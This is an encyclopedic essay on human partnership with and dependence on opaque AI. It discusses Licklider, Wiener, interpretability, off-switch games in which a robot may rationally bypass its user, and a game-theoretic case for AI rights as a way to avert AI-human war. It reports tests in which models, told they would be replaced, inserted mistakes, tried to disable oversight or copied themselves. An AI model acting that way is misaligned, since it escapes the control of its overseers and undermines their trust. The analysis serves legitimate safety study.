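# Partnership with and dependence on AI systems that humans cannot fully understand

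## What partnership, dependence and understanding mean here

Many people now use results from artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose workings they cannot follow. A radiologist may open a chest scan on which a program has marked a possible tumour. The program may have a good record even though neither she nor the engineers who built it can say why it marked that spot. Philosophers, engineers and political theorists disagree about whether she and the program can count as partners, whether she should act on a mark she cannot explain, and what she and her patients could lose if she comes to need the program.

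### Two papers from 1960

Both the hope and the worry go back to March 1960, when a scientist could wait a week for a computer to answer a question. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published that month, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that people and computers would work together so closely that a person could think with a machine as with a colleague whose abilities fill in for their own. He took as his model a kind of fig tree and the only insect that pollinates it, a small wasp whose larva lives and feeds inside the fig. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, which in turn depends on the tree for food.

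His evidence was a diary he kept in the spring and summer of 1957 of what he did in the hours he counted as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting ready to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs, and teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he had to compare six measurements of how well listeners understand speech against noise. No two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours converting the figures, then saw the answer within seconds. He was embarrassed that clerical effort, more than intellectual difficulty, had decided which problems he took on.

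Licklider admitted that a sample of one proves little, but he used it to propose a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which the machine had no routine. Computers would do the routine work between decisions. They would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, though Licklider expected them to stay "clearly secondary" there. Programs that look for tumours do this kind of work, and hospitals now have to ask whether the program or the doctor is secondary.

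He saw symbiosis as lying between two other ways of working with machines. Older machines had merely extended a person's arm or eye. In some newer automated systems, people did the jobs that engineers had failed to automate, and were there "more to help than to be helped". He did not expect symbiosis to last, because he thought machines would probably outdo the human brain in most of its functions one day. A study group for the Air Force had guessed that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. By his reckoning, that left five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

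Two months later, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, considered the same coupling of person and machine and worried about the machine's speed. His example was a checkers program that reviewed past games, adjusted the weight it gave to various features of a position, and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener granted that people can perhaps eventually understand any machine they build. But he warned that the machine may have finished its task by then, leaving the operator too late to prevent harm, like a driver who sees a wall too late to brake.

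An off switch does not solve this, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator who cannot keep up with a machine's data to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who falls over because his muscles work but his brain no longer receives signals about their position. So people should be sure of the purpose they give a fast machine before they start it. For example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs for maximum output may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

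Wiener also saw a difficulty in wanting a machine to be both clever and obedient. Slaveholders had wanted the same of their slaves, and he supposed that many learned Greek slaves had in practice directed their less intelligent Roman masters. Wiener was more worried than Licklider, yet he expected the human brain to keep its lead for longer. He thought that for a long time there would always be some level of reasoning at which the brain did better, though that level would keep rising. Licklider conceded that machines would surpass the brain in the distant future, and looked forward to the years before then.

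### Tool, partner, delegate, master

An AI system can have different roles, depending on who sets the goal, who can check the result and who can stop the process. Naming these roles makes the debate easier to follow.

| Role of the AI system | Who sets the goal | Who can check the result | Who can stop the process | In the case of a scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The radiologist | The radiologist, by repeating the work | The radiologist | Software measures a shadow that she has found |
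| Partner | The radiologist, sometimes after a suggestion from the system | The radiologist, while the system also catches her slips | The radiologist | She and the program each read the scan, and she settles the differences |
| Delegate | The hospital | A doctor could, but none does so case by case | The hospital | The program clears scans that no doctor opens |
| Master | The system, or whoever controls it | Nobody in the hospital | Nobody, without halting care | The program determines whom to scan and what counts as disease, and the staff carry this out |

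*Partnership* means an arrangement in which human and AI each contribute something the other lacks, and the human can still judge the AI's work, correct it and leave the arrangement. *Delegation* means handing a decision or task to an AI system and acting on the result without redoing it. The two may look the same to an onlooker. A tired radiologist who accepts every mark a program makes on a scan, without looking at the scan herself, has delegated the reading even if she is officially the program's supervisor.

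*Dependence* is reliance that one could not end without serious loss, and it can develop with any of the four roles. A hospital depends on a tool if nobody there remembers how to measure a shadow on a scan by hand. A hospital that lets a program clear half its scans, but keeps enough practised radiologists to take the work back the next day, delegates a lot but depends little on the program. *Epistemic dependence* means holding a belief on the authority of a source whose reasons one cannot check. Patients have always depended on their doctors in this way.

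By these definitions, the fig and the wasp are not partners, since neither can leave. They depend on each other equally, whereas human dependence on AI could be one-sided, as when a hospital comes to need a program that does not depend on it.

### Why the makers cannot follow their own system

Understanding a system here means being able to follow how it gets from input to output. Someone who understood the scan-reading program could say which features of the image led it to mark a tumour, and could therefore guess which patients it would get wrong. Checking a result doesn't require this understanding. A biopsy, in which a doctor removes a piece of tissue and examines it, can confirm that the tumour is there without explaining why the program marked it.

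*Opacity* is the condition of a system whose route people cannot follow. In the checkers program of 1960 there was not much route to follow: a fixed list of features, such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, each with a weight. The programmer had chosen the features and could name them. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, also works by weights, but its makers do not choose the features. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up and puts the sum through a fixed curve:

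$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here the $x$'s are the incoming numbers, the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant and $f$ is the curve. The incoming numbers in the first layer are the brightness of the points in the scan, and the outgoing number from the last layer is an estimate of how likely a tumour is.

Engineers start with random weights. They run a small batch of scans with known diagnoses through the network, measure how far its estimates miss, and have a computer shift every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the miss. They repeat this with new batches until the estimates are good. The engineers write the procedure that sets the weights, but the resulting values depend on the scans. Afterwards they can print out all the weights, often many millions of them, and still not learn how the network judged the mark on one patient's lung. Each weight's effect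 depends on a great many others, and because each layer bends its sums through the curve $f$, nobody can work out the contributions one at a time and add them together. Interpretability, the research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, has recovered parts of the routes from input to output.

Complexity of this kind is one of three sources of opacity that the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. Another is secrecy, since the company that sells the program may refuse to disclose how it works. The third is a lack of technical training. Even if the company publishes everything, the radiologist may not understand it because she has never learned to read code. People often confuse these three sources, although they need different remedies. A law can compel disclosure, and a hospital can hire somebody with the technical training that its doctors lack.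 Neither step helps when the company's own engineers can see every number and still cannot follow the computation. The hospital can then wait for better research, use a simpler program, or go ahead without understanding.

Philosophers mostly use a definition that Paul Humphreys developed for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if, at t, X does not know some element of it that is epistemically relevant, meaning relevant to knowing whether the output deserves belief. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. The first kind of opacity can be temporary. A radiologist who does not know which hospitals supplied a program's training scans can ask, and the answer would make the program a little less opaque to her. But neither she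 nor any team of people could examine every step by which one scan passes through the program's millions of weights, so the program is essentially opaque to them.

Taken literally, the weaker definition covers nearly everything, because one unknown element is enough. The radiologist does not know every step by which the scanner built up its picture, or how her own eye picks out a shadow. Opacity alone therefore cannot be what makes AI troubling. How much is hidden and whether it bears on the decision matter more. Humphreys allowed for this, since what counts as relevant in his account varies with the process, as when one mathematician needs a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write down. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Ramón Alvarado (2021) objected that accounts in this tradition trace opacity to some limitation of the person, such as missing skill or a finite mind. He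 argued that some opacity has other sources. If he is right, better-trained or even cleverer people would not get rid of it.

According to Humphreys, theories of knowledge had nearly always assumed that humans do the knowing. He concluded from his definition that this no longer held in a growing number of sciences, because "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" already existed. This left people with the problem of how to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities. For the time being, they would face it in what he called the hybrid scenario, in which machines do part of the science and humans still have to use it.

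### AI systems in late 2026

A program that reads scans is narrower than the general AI systems of late 2026, which write software and carry out research tasks over many steps. METR, an organisation that tests such systems, estimates a 50% time horizon for each in its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. This is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would take, at which the system should succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's model o3 at about 110 minutes. Since May 2026 the tracker has carried a warning that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. AI systems also help to build their successors. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that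 the benchmark scores of the AI company's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with human researchers still in control. The horizons, however, are based on well-specified tasks that a computer can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI systems manage far shorter tasks on real work than the charts suggest.

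### Five views

Some researchers, following Licklider, hold that AI can be a partner if designers build it to work with people instead of replacing them. Others expect AI systems to have aims of their own, and look for a bargain under which humans and AI would both do better by coexisting than by fighting. Defenders of reliance without understanding think that a good enough record can justify acting on a result nobody can explain. Critics of opaque decision systems object that people who cannot learn why a system judged them as it did lose part of their ability to govern themselves. A final group argues that many small, sensible acts of delegation could add up to a dependence that nobody can reverse.

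Much of this depends on facts. The case for partnership holds only if the radiologist adds something even when the program reads scans better than she does. Whether she could ever go back to reading them alone depends on what years of reliance do to her skill and judgement. If researchers learn to trace how a network reaches its conclusions, the dispute over acting without understanding will matter much less. Until then, some of the best evidence is how automated decisions have already affected the people subject to them. The oversight that hospitals and governments readily promise is useful only if the person in charge can detect a fault, has the power to stop or correct the system, and has a reason to use that power.

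## The case that AI can be a partner by design

Licklider expected better engineering to produce the partnership he hoped for, and many researchers still do. They can point out that people already work well with partners whose inner workings they cannot follow. A radiologist does not know how a colleague's brain picks out a shadow on a scan. She can work with him because he knows what she is looking for, describes what he sees in terms she uses, and has studied the same anatomy. If that is enough to make him a partner, engineers can try to build a program with the same knowledge and ability to communicate.

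### What a thought partner would need

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, set out what the engineers would have to build. By a "thought partner" they mean a person or AI system that works with somebody to push a piece of thinking forward. They ask three things of an AI thought partner:

- It understands the user, including her goals, her plans, her mistaken beliefs and the limits of her time and memory. It would treat an expert differently from a child.
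- The user understands it, because it acts in ways she can read and communicates in ways she finds natural.
- Both understand the world, which means that the system is accurate and that the two work from a shared picture of the task.

The demand that users understand the system requires only that they understand how it behaves, not the computation behind it. The risk is that a program could be easy to understand and still mislead. For example, it might explain its mark on a scan by pointing to the ragged edge of a shadow. That would make sense to a radiologist, even if the edge had no effect on the program's estimate.

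Collins and colleagues want engineers to change how they build the systems. The usual method is to train a large neural network on human text and feedback, and hope that an understanding of people emerges. They would add explicit models of the user, the task and the world, in a form that people can inspect and edit. The system would update these models by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

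$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{words}) = \frac{P(\text{words} \mid \text{goal}) \times P(\text{goal})}{P(\text{words})}$$

CLIPS, a program they describe, works this way. A cook asks it to prepare the vegetables while she kneads the dough. Suppose CLIPS starts out rating pizza and salad as equally likely, and a cook who wants pizza is nine times as likely to make this request as one who wants salad. The probability of pizza then rises from 50 to 90 per cent, and CLIPS can get the toppings ready. Anyone who wonders why can look up the goals it considered and how likely it rated each.

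Another program, WatChat, answers programmers who ask why their code produced a surprising result. Suppose a programmer adds the text "2" to the number 2 and gets 22 because her programming language joined them as text. WatChat searches for the mistaken belief that would have led her to expect 4, which is that the language turns text into numbers before adding. It then explains the result by correcting that belief. In this example, one of the requirements depends on another, since the program can make itself understood only because it has a model of what she misunderstands.

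These designs are still partly opaque. CLIPS uses a large language model, a neural network trained on text, to estimate how likely a cook with a given goal is to use certain words, so one of the numbers in its formula comes from a network that nobody can follow. In medicine, Collins and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that no system yet met their requirements. Some of the weaknesses they criticized in neural networks, such as trouble planning towards unfamiliar goals, were those of the models of the time. But a newer model can plan much better and be just as hard to follow, so their argument for models that people can inspect still holds.

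A system that understands its user also has power over her. Collins and colleagues describe software that designs animated stories by simulating what an audience will infer from each event and choosing events that lead it to the intended belief. They concede that people could use such models of the mind to mislead, watch or manipulate others. They also worry that thought partners could weaken critical thinking, so they want designers to plan how people will use the system as carefully as they plan the system itself. For example, a hospital could require the radiologist to record her own reading before the program shows its mark.

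### Partner or part of the mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave a more radical account of how people and their devices work together, arguing that some thinking happens outside the head. *Shedding Light on the Extended Mind* recounts their thought experiment, in which Inga and Otto both want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto has a poor memory and looks the address up in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers held that Otto already believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it. They argued from a parity principle, which *Situated Psychology* reproduces: if people would readily call a process thinking when it happened in the head, they should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

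Clark has since applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", and that recognising this should change how people think about both the threats and the promises of AI. By that reasoning, someone who thinks with a chatbot is doing what people have long done with pen and paper.

Otto, however, wrote the address down himself, so when he trusts the notebook, he trusts his own earlier judgement. An AI system that drafts a paragraph or proposes a diagnosis supplies something its user may never have thought. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "midtended" for this kind of thinking. They place it between creation that a person directs from within and the extended mind's use of outside resources. A writer who lets a program finish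 her sentence may partly learn from the program what she meant to say.

The extended mind is also an awkward model for partnership, which requires some distance between the partners. The radiologist can correct the program only if she treats its mark as a claim to check, whereas Otto questions his notebook no more than Inga questions her memory. Otto is better off with the notebook, but he also depends on it. On the thesis as *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* presents it, the notebook is a constituent of his mind, so he cannot give it up without losing part of his memory.

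### A machine with a reason to defer

Partnership also requires that people can overrule the machine. Engineers can fit an off switch, but a machine that pursues a goal may have a reason to disable it, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it. Russell proposes building machines that aim at what people want while remaining uncertain what that is. *The Off-Switch Game*, co-written by Russell (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan et al., 2016), uses a simple model to show why such a machine would leave its switch alone.

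In the model, a robot is considering an action worth some amount $U$ to a human. It can act at once and bypass her, which gives her $U$. It can switch itself off, which gives her 0. Or it can tell her its plan and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do whatever is best for her. She knows $U$, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is then worth, on average,

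$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4.$$

A human who always judges rightly would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to her is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8.$$

The robot does better by leaving her the switch because it learns something about $U$ from her choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait for her.

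People do make mistakes, though. If the human wrongly stops a good action, or wrongly allows a bad one, at the same rate $e$, deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.2 \times (-20) \times e = 8 - 12e.$$

This equals 4 when $e$ is one third. If she errs more often than that, the robot serves her better by ignoring her, so this kind of deference depends on human competence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. In their view, a car that gave such a young passenger an easy way to switch it off would be badly designed.

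Human competence also has to rise as the machine gets surer of what people want. With the same payoffs of +10 and −20, the margin for human error shrinks quickly:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

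A human who is wrong one time in ten is well worth consulting in the first case, but no longer in the other two.

This arithmetic is harsh on people, because it assumes that they err as often when a lot is at stake as when little is. In the paper's own model of an imperfect human, she lets an action go ahead with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-U/\beta)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means noisier judgement. Her mistakes then cluster where they matter least. If $\beta$ is 10, she wrongly stops the +10 action 27 per cent of the time but allows the −20 action only 12 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is worth about 5.4, still more than acting at once. So people can get a good deal wrong and remain worth consulting, as long as they usually catch the worst cases.

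Designers could try to keep the robot deferential by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off. A robot that is too certain has less reason to accept correction from a human it knows to be irrational, while one that is too uncertain keeps waiting and gets little done.

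The human in the original game also knows everything the robot knows about the situation, which is rarely true of people who work with an opaque system. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, again with Russell as a co-author, dropped that assumption. In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

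| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user must decide knowing only which version she has. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code would on average do harm, and agrees on version 2.0, where it would do good. The average payoff over the four combinations is then 1. The assistant can raise it to 1.75 by running the older code without asking, since at worst that code fails harmlessly, and asking only about the newer code, which might crash the computer.

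The user in this example makes no errors of reasoning, but the assistant sometimes bypasses her because she cannot see what it sees. Garber and colleagues proved that an assistant never needs to wait for the user if it observes everything she observes, and can always wait for her if she observes everything it observes. If the assistant can pass on all it has observed, she can safely make the final decision. This is another reason to want a system that people understand. But partial remedies, such as giving the user more information or giving the assistant a limited way to send her messages, sometimes mean that the best strategy for the pair involves less deference.

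Both papers assume a machine that already aims at the human's good, and both consider only a single decision, on which getting her advice has no drawbacks. Neither shows how to train a neural network to have that aim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot with another source of information about human wishes might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

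### Whether "partner" is the right word

Some critics think that even a machine that deferred perfectly should not be called a "partner". Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson argued in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023) that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, who can act on intentions and bear responsibility. An AI system may have some freedom over means, but people choose its ends, and they may not be the people who work with it, since employers will own most of the AI "co-workers". Licklider left goal-setting to people, but in a hospital those people could be the managers who buy the scan-reading program and the company that sells it, rather than the radiologist.

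The cognitive scientist Olivia Guest objects that talk of intelligent machines hides human work. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to do some of people's mental labour, so even an abacus can qualify as AI. Guest sorts these relationships into enhancement, which benefits people; replacement, which is neutral; and displacement, which harms them. According to the paper's 2025 preprint, people who learn the abacus get better at mental arithmetic, and adults who can already add lose little by using a calculator. A child who uses a calculator too early may never learn to add, which is why primary schools restrict them.

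Guest classes all of today's generative AI as displacement, whether a language model writes an essay, an image generator makes a picture or a chatbot provides company. The user contributes little beyond a prompt, and does not see the programmers, the badly paid workers who refine the output, or the writers and artists whose work the companies took as training data. Guest also considers the adaptation one-sided, because people have to adjust to the machine's constraints. If Guest is right, current products fail the requirement that a thought partner understand its user.

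One of Guest's historical cases is Katherine Johnson, a mathematician at NASA when "computer" was still a job title for people. After NASA brought in electronic computers, staff asked her to check a trajectory that a machine had calculated, and she found it correct. She could do this because she had worked out such trajectories herself. Electronic computers then displaced the human ones. If a partnership needs people like Johnson to check the machine, it also needs a way to train their successors once the machine does the work they would have learned from.

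Guest's verdict on generative AI seems too sweeping, however. In the calculator example, the same device harms a child but leaves an adult's skills mostly intact, so the harm depends on who uses it and when. The same may well be true of chatbots, but only measurement can settle how often they displace skills or add to them.

Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids defended a more modest idea of partnership in *Can a Robot Be a Good Colleague?* (2020), arguing that a robot can behave in many of the ways people expect of a good colleague. People care a great deal about the inner lives of their friends and lovers but less about those of their colleagues, so a machine without an inner life could more easily be a good colleague than a good friend.

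This answers the complaint that machines lack real intentions, but it does not address who owns them. A human consultant can be courteous, reliable and skilled while working for a firm whose interests conflict with the client's. Collins and colleagues warn that the word "teammate" implies an equal footing between person and machine, and that a system may be only superficially aligned with its users while serving more powerful interests. If partnership requires that the human can judge the machine, correct it and stop using it, some arrangements with AI could qualify. But a radiologist whose hospital makes her use a program cannot stop using it without changing jobs, however well the program behaves.

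### What experts expected in early 2026

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, in the United States, surveyed technology experts about life with AI between December 2025 and February 2026. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports the views of 386 of them, some 82 per cent of whom expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life and key systems within ten years. None of the published multiple-choice questions was about partnership, but one was about how satisfied most people would be with AI's level of influence over their lives. The experts split almost evenly, with 31 per cent predicting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32 per cent the reverse, and 33 per cent an equal amount of each.

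Of the more than 200 essays the experts wrote, the editors put 16 in a chapter on humans and AI working together, which appears online as the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Ultimate Team-Up*. In it, the Harvard researcher David Weinberger recommends treating language models as "dialogic partners" instead of "vending machines for answers". The futurist John Smart foresees a symbiosis in which people eventually grant AI systems rights. Paul Jones, an information scientist, is less sure who will be in charge. He asks whether people will become centaurs, with a human mind directing a fast horse, or reverse centaurs, in which the horse supplies the brain. Anderson and Rainie found that, across all the essays, the experts worried most about the loss of human agency.

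The sample was not random, so the percentages cannot be generalized to all experts. The center chose whom to invite and encouraged them to share the link. It sent more than 4,000 invitations and received fewer than one response for every ten. The survey's wording also blurs the distinction between a partner and a master. In answer to one question, 56 per cent said that AI would come to "influence, guide or control" most or nearly all human activities and decisions. An expert who expected good advice from AI could have given the same answer as one who expected to take orders from it.

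## The case for coexistence by bargain between humans and AI

The off-switch game assumes that the machine aims at its user's good. If engineers cannot build such a machine, people may have to live with AI systems that have aims of their own, on terms that both sides have reason to keep. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that the law should let such systems make contracts, hold property and sue. Companies already have these rights, even though their goals often differ from those of the people they deal with.

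Salib and Goldstein consider AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones, which can anticipate what people will do, and whose abilities are very roughly human, since people can switch off a much weaker system and a much stronger one could ignore them. A system whose only goal was to find prime numbers would compete with people for computers and electricity, even if it were neither conscious nor hostile. As early signs of trouble, Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which researchers told AI models that systems with different goals would replace them. Some models then slipped mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight, or tried to copy themselves to other servers. Because the situations were staged, the tests show that models can behave this way, but not that models have lasting aims.

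### Why each side might strike first

Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. If it pursues a goal its owner doesn't want, it takes up computers that a better successor could use, so the owner has reason to delete or retrain it. Either would prevent the system from reaching its goal, so it has reason to resist. Since the police and the government would back the owner, the system also has reason to disable anyone who might intervene.

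Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each player can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to permanently disempower it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

They chose the numbers only to illustrate the order in which each side ranks the outcomes. If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better to attack in either case, and the same is true of humans. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

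The dilemma arises only if a side gains more by attacking a peaceful opponent than by staying peaceful itself. If war destroyed so much that a one-sided attack yielded 2,500 instead of 5,000, two sides that trusted each other would have no reason to fight. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could describe the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

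Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because a system that already expects deletion has nothing to lose. A legal right not to be deleted looks more promising. In the paper's example, humans still make the AI work for them but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 and they get 3,500, so the AI does better by obeying than by attacking. This works only if there is enough to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division satisfies both. Humans also give up something every day they honour the right, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it.

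### How trade changes the sums

Buyers and sellers face a small version of the same dilemma. A buyer who pays first may get no goods, and a seller who delivers first may get no money. They trade anyway because a court can make whoever breaks the contract pay damages. No court could enforce a contract in which humans and AI agree not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left. But a court could enforce a deal in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computer time.

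In Salib and Goldstein's model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. That is tiny next to 5,000, but the two sides can trade again and again, whereas a conqueror wins only once. After 1,667 trades each has earned 5,001, and the table changes:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| AI keeps trading | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI more than 5,000; humans more than 5,000 |

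These numbers also come from Salib and Goldstein. The AI needs property rights to keep what it earns, and the right to sue anyone who damages it or its property. Once it owns property, courts can also deter it with fines. Salib and Goldstein would not give it the right to copy itself, improve itself or keep its activities private, because any of these could let it gain power quickly or in secret. They make no firm recommendation on whether it should be allowed to vote.

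Peace is now stable, but so is war, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. How much suspicion can the peace survive? Suppose that trade will be worth $V$ in total to the AI, and that it puts the probability of a human attack at $p$. Trading is the better choice only if

$$p < \frac{V-5000}{V-4000}.$$

After 1,667 trades, $V$ is 5,001, and even a one-in-a-thousand suspicion of attack makes attacking the better choice. With 2,000 trades ahead, the AI can tolerate a 50 per cent chance of attack, and with about 3,300 it can tolerate 83 per cent. So the gains from trade have to be well above the gains from conquest, and Salib and Goldstein expect that they will be. They add that passing a law to give AI systems rights would itself be a sign that humans mean to cooperate.

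The trading must also be likely to last. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would plan to attack just before it, then just before the one before that, and so on back to the start. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that no end is fixed. They also ignore discounting (counting later gains for less) and write that including it would generally just mean more trades. This is true only within limits. If each trade has a probability $q$ of being the last, trade is worth $3/q$ on average, which exceeds the 5,000 prize for attacking only when $q$ is below 0.06 per cent. At one trade a day, that allows about a 20 per cent chance each year that trading will end. An AI system that expected a newer model to take its customers within months would expect too little from future trade to deter it from attacking. Trade also makes both sides richer, so there is more to seize, but the prize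 in the model stays at 5,000.

Salib and Goldstein draw their evidence that trade prevents violence from human conflicts. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible, but in neither case did one side expect to overtake the other at every kind of work.

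### People with little to sell

If people have nothing to offer, the AI has no reason to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein think AI will probably eventually do every economically valuable task better than people, but argue that human work could still be worth buying because of comparative advantage. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her own time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use its chips for work it values more.

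Comparative advantage determines who does which job, but it does not guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Research done in an hour | Servers repaired in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | $100 worth | 50 |
| Person | $0.50 worth | 1 |

The AI is better than the person at both research and server repair. But the AI gives up $2 worth of research for each server it repairs, while the person gives up only 50 cents' worth. Both gain if the AI pays her between 50 cents and $2 per server. If she repairs one server an hour, she can earn at most $20 in a ten-hour day. If food and housing cost her $30 a day, she cannot live on her wages, even though the AI gains by hiring her.

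Salib and Goldstein expect that more capable AIs will generally gain more by hiring people. But this depends on what the AI gets better at. If the value of an hour of its research doubles from $100 to $200 and it still repairs 50 servers an hour, it will pay a human technician up to $4 per server, and she can make a living. If it also learns to repair 200 servers an hour, it will pay her no more than $1 per server.

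Salib and Goldstein reply that pay could be high if an AI's chip time is valuable enough. An AI that is short of chips but not energy could also pay people in energy or medical discoveries. People would also keep working for one another, with better technology. But Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if the AI lacks energy, because people need energy to live. The AI would then have reason to take the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a powerful AI would end the shortage first, perhaps by developing nuclear fusion.

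All this could happen, but the model does not imply that it will. The model also treats humanity as a single player. The peace between "humans" and "AIs" would hold even if people who own land and computers grew rich from trade with AI while those with only their labour to sell went hungry.

### When AI is the stronger side

If AI becomes stronger than the courts, nobody can force it to honour a contract. Salib and Goldstein argue that force is unnecessary as long as AI gains more from trade than from war. If a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect 40 per cent from fighting. Both therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than that.

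The same reasoning is less comforting when the sides are unequal. If the AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war that destroys only 5 per cent of resources, fighting would leave it with about 90 per cent of the original resources on average, and humans with about 5 per cent. Both sides can still do better by splitting the resources peacefully, but the split need not give humans more than about 10 per cent. Humans would be safe from attack, but they would depend on a party that could dictate terms.

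A stronger party may also act against its own long-term interest. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the property of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreigners grew reluctant to do business in Portugal, which damaged its trade, but neither the king nor the nobility could do much about it. Salib and Goldstein use this example to explain why AI systems would need legal protection, but it applies equally to humans who trade with a stronger AI.

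Salib and Goldstein suggest that an AI should have rights only if it does not use its wealth to become more dangerous. People would then have to know what the AI was doing with its wealth, and its opacity could prevent that. A buyer can test a vaccine without understanding how the AI designed it, but the test will not reveal whether the AI is also preparing an attack. Salib and Goldstein take seriously the risk that wealth itself could give an AI the means to attack, but they argue that granting rights, where it makes any difference, is more likely to prevent a conflict than to cause one. If an AI were so powerful that it neither needed nor feared people, they think people would die whether or not it had rights.

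### What people might owe the machines

Salib and Goldstein's argument does not depend on whether AI systems can suffer. If they can, keeping people safe from them may mean treating them badly. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims noted that safety researchers confine, deceive, monitor and alter AI systems, all of which would raise ethical questions if done to humans or other animals. They judged the tension between safety and welfare to be moderately strong and called for measures that serve both.

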